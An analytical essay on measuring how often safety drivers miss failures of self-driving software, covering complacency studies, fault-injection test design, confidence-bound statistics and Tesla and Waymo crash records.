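*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) found that people detected failures about equally well on displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. But each of the 96 participants monitored all three displays at once and divided their attention roughly equally between them, so they may have formed one overall level of trust. A safety driver supervises a single car, so the experiment can't show how supervision changes as that car becomes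 more reliable.

Earlier research on automation tends to suggest that the effect is real. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still did worse than people doing the task manually. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis of a related pattern called the "lumberjack effect", where the more of a task the automation does, the worse people perform when it fails. This pattern concerns how much the automation does rather than how often it fails, but it is relevant here because self-driving software does nearly all of the task.

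Drivers will therefore probably miss a larger share of failures as failures become rarer. The size of the increase is unknown at the failure rates that matter. Even the "near-perfect" system failed twice in 40 minutes, and a car at 25 mph that failed as often would fail about every 8 miles.

### Ways to estimate the miss probability

A developer can stage failures in a simulator or on a closed course, or look for real ones in road recordings.

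| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Can include failures too dangerous to stage in a car | Drivers know that nothing can hurt them |
| Closed-course fault injection | Real car, real motion and real controls | Drivers expect a test, and only some failures are safe to stage |
| Road incidents | Real failures during real shifts | Failures are rare, and someone has to find the ones nobody caught |

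Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system, which here includes the driver, responds. The Volvo experiments, first reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), are a good model because the car behaved well for half an hour before it failed to avoid an object. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, so the 95% confidence interval for the miss probability for that failure is roughly 18% to 39%.

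Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues report that drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, as they came over a crest. The vehicle in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before the test car would reach it. A driver who noticed it early had much more than 3 seconds to prepare, so the result depends on how the test was staged as well as on the driver.

Drivers were also more likely to crash if, earlier in the drive, they had paid little attention to the road ahead, stared at it unusually fixedly or been slow to respond to reminders. Of those who crashed, 70% had paid little attention to the road. A company could watch for these warning signs during ordinary shifts, but would also need to know how common they were among drivers who didn't crash.

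The car has to fail in these tests, because a driver who doesn't intervene has missed something only if intervention was needed. In a track study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI), 36 drivers encountered a box in their lane that the car was supposed to brake for or steer around by itself. The drivers glanced at the box but generally did not intervene. This is evidence that they trusted the car, but it doesn't show how many would have intervened if the car had kept heading for the box.

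Road incidents are the most realistic source of data but accumulate slowly. If the software fails once per 10,000 miles, collecting 300 failures takes 3 million miles. At 25 mph, that is 120,000 hours, or about a year's work for 60 full-time drivers. By then the developer would have changed the software many times, which would also have changed what the drivers expect of it.

### How many trials are enough

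Suppose a developer stages *N* failures and the driver catches them all. If the true miss probability is *m* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *m*)^*N*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound of

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*),

which is close to 3/*N*. After 100 trials without a miss, the bound is 2.95%. Showing that the miss probability is below 1% takes about 300 trials, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

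Zhao and colleagues explain that such a bound means a driver who missed more than 3% of failures would have had at most a 5% chance of getting through 100 trials without a miss. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the driver misses fewer than 3% of failures.

To show with 95% confidence that a driver's miss probability is below 1%, a developer needs 299 trials if the driver misses none, 473 if the driver misses one and 628 if the driver misses two. The driver's true miss probability must be well below 1% to give a good chance of passing. A driver who truly misses 0.5% of failures would get through 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time, while one who misses 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

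The target for the driver's miss rate should come from the software's failure rate. If the software fails once per 10,000 miles and the developer wants at most one unmitigated failure per 500,000 miles, the driver can miss no more than 2% of failures. Showing this takes 149 trials without a miss. A developer that picks a round number of trials without considering the failure rate does not know what level of safety it has demonstrated.

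Testing 30 drivers ten times each costs less than recruiting 300 drivers, but it is more likely to leave out the few who often miss failures. Suppose one driver in 20 misses every failure and the rest miss none, so the average miss probability is 5%. A sample of 30 drivers has a 21% chance of including none of the drivers who miss failures, and would then produce 300 trials without a miss. With 300 different drivers, the chance of seeing no misses is practically zero.

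A company with only 30 safety drivers could test them all, so it wouldn't have to worry about whom the sample left out. But if a driver caught ten out of ten failures, that would show only that this driver misses fewer than about 26% of failures.

Drivers who have just seen a failure watch for the next one. In George, Suryana and colleagues' *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), 24 people supervised a simulated car that silently steered towards a motorcyclist once in each of eight automated trials. The researchers had warned them that the system might cause collisions. Each trial covered about 1.4 kilometres, so failures came roughly once a mile. That rate suited the study's aim of finding out how much control drivers felt they had, but in a test of safety drivers it would be at the frequent-failure end of Koopman and Osyk's scale.

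Giving each driver a single surprise avoids this problem, but then 300 trials require 300 drivers. As a compromise, the company could hide a few failures among weeks of ordinary closed-course work. Drivers would still learn that the company injects faults, and knowing this might keep them alert. If so, the company should keep injecting faults for as long as it relies on the results.

### Failures that are hard for both driver and car

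Brad Ideas argues that the car's and driver's errors should be reasonably independent. Sometimes they may offset each other, because complex traffic confuses the software but makes the driver more careful. Their errors can also coincide, because darkness, glare and heavy rain make a pedestrian harder for both cameras and people to see.

Zhao and colleagues make the related point that the chance of any backup succeeding, whether human or mechanical, depends on which failures reach it. The mix of those failures changes as the software improves. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures per million miles, and drivers miss 1% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. If an update then fixes 90% of the easy failures but none of the hard ones, drivers would miss a larger share of the failures that remain.

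| Per million miles | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Easy failures | 90 | 9 |
| Hard failures | 10 | 10 |
| Missed failures | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Overall miss probability | 6% | 27% |

Failures fall by 81% but missed failures fall by only 14%, so the overall miss probability more than quadruples even though the drivers' alertness has not changed. A rising miss probability is therefore not proof of complacency, and retraining drivers would do little to reverse this increase.

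The same problem affects testing. A developer that staged only easy failures would measure a miss probability of 1% and underestimate the danger in both columns. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object similarly to relying on miles driven, because the statistics assume failures are random and independent, and some are neither. A low sun could cause the same failure in every car on an east-facing road. Staged failures should include the conditions that are worst for people, and the developer should report results for each kind of failure separately before weighting them by how often that kind occurs on the road.

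### Whether safety drivers make testing safe enough

Brad Ideas argues for testing with safety drivers by comparing it with risks society already accepts. Inexperienced teenagers are allowed to drive so that they can improve, and pizza deliveries are tolerated for much less benefit. If a test car and its driver together crash no more often than an ordinary motorist, they put the public at no more risk than those deliveries do, and what the car learns improves the whole fleet. The post suggests measuring how often safety drivers miss a failure and combining that with the car's record. It gives approximate human benchmarks of one police-reported accident per 500,000 miles, one injury accident per 2 million and one death per 80 million.

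This is a sensible standard because a developer can check it. If the automation fails once per 10,000 miles and one in five unmitigated failures causes a police-reported crash, a driver who misses 10% of failures would just match the human benchmark. Crashes from other causes would push the total above it, so the driver would have to miss fewer than 10%. Demonstrating a miss probability below 10% takes only 29 successful trials, but they must be independent and realistic, which is difficult to achieve.

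MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, says research has shown that humans make poor safety drivers. It argues that systems relying on a human fallback might be more dangerous than fully automated ones, because drivers need time to grasp the situation and lack formal training on their vehicles. The lack of training applies more to car owners than to professional safety drivers, although the Tempe operator failed despite being trained.

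MITRE's comparison also needs care. A miss probability can't exceed 100%, so adding a driver to a given car can't increase its unmitigated failures. But the driver could make the car more dangerous overall by taking over badly and causing new crashes. The developer might also put worse software on the road because someone is there to catch its errors. Uber did something like this when it suppressed emergency braking and relied on the operator to act. If supervision leads a developer to deploy a less safe car, the developer should have to show that the driver more than makes up for the added risk.

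### Crash records from supervised testing

According to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*, Tesla reported 14 crashes involving its supervised Austin robotaxis to the federal regulator between the service's launch in June 2025 and January 2026. The news site Electrek estimated that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by then, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor crash per 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis appeared to crash about four times as often.

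Fourteen crashes are enough to rule out chance as the whole explanation. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. The comparison with human drivers is less certain, because the federal reports and Tesla's figure for human drivers may count different events. Dagens reports one crash per 98,000 miles for Waymo's driverless cars, which would make them more than twice as crash-prone as people by the same comparison. But Boshouwers notes in *Tesla's Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers* that Waymo has reported collision rates below those of human drivers. Minor bumps that human drivers never report probably account for part of the difference.

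The reports also make it hard to assign blame. One crash involved a bus and a stationary robotaxi, and no supervisor could easily have prevented it. In two others, the robotaxi reversed into a pole or a tree. Jacobs writes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla's heavy redactions make it difficult to distinguish software faults from late human interventions.

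Boshouwers points out that the monitors presumably prevented some crashes, so the software alone might have done worse. How much worse depends on *m*, which can't be determined from the crash record. If every missed failure caused a crash and there were no other crashes, one crash per 57,000 miles could mean a failure every 5,700 miles if the monitors missed 10% of failures, or every 28,500 miles if they missed 50%. The performance of monitors in the passenger seat is also weak evidence of what a safety driver behind the wheel could do.

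Tesla later reported a better result without supervision. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) describes the company's July claim. Even if "notable" covered every crash, zero in 380,000 miles would be compatible with a true rate as high as one per 127,000 miles. The robotaxis could therefore still crash more often than Tesla's average driver, although the result would be a clear improvement on the supervised record.

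Crash rates can also change because driving conditions change. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that crashes rose faster than miles driven, both for robotaxis and for owners supervising Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Among owners, a valley of degraded supervision could produce this pattern, but so could harder roads, since the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year.

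Deaths are too rare to settle whether an automated fleet is safer than human drivers. At the human rate of one death per 80 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. Waymo had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles when Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 78% chance of covering that distance without a death.
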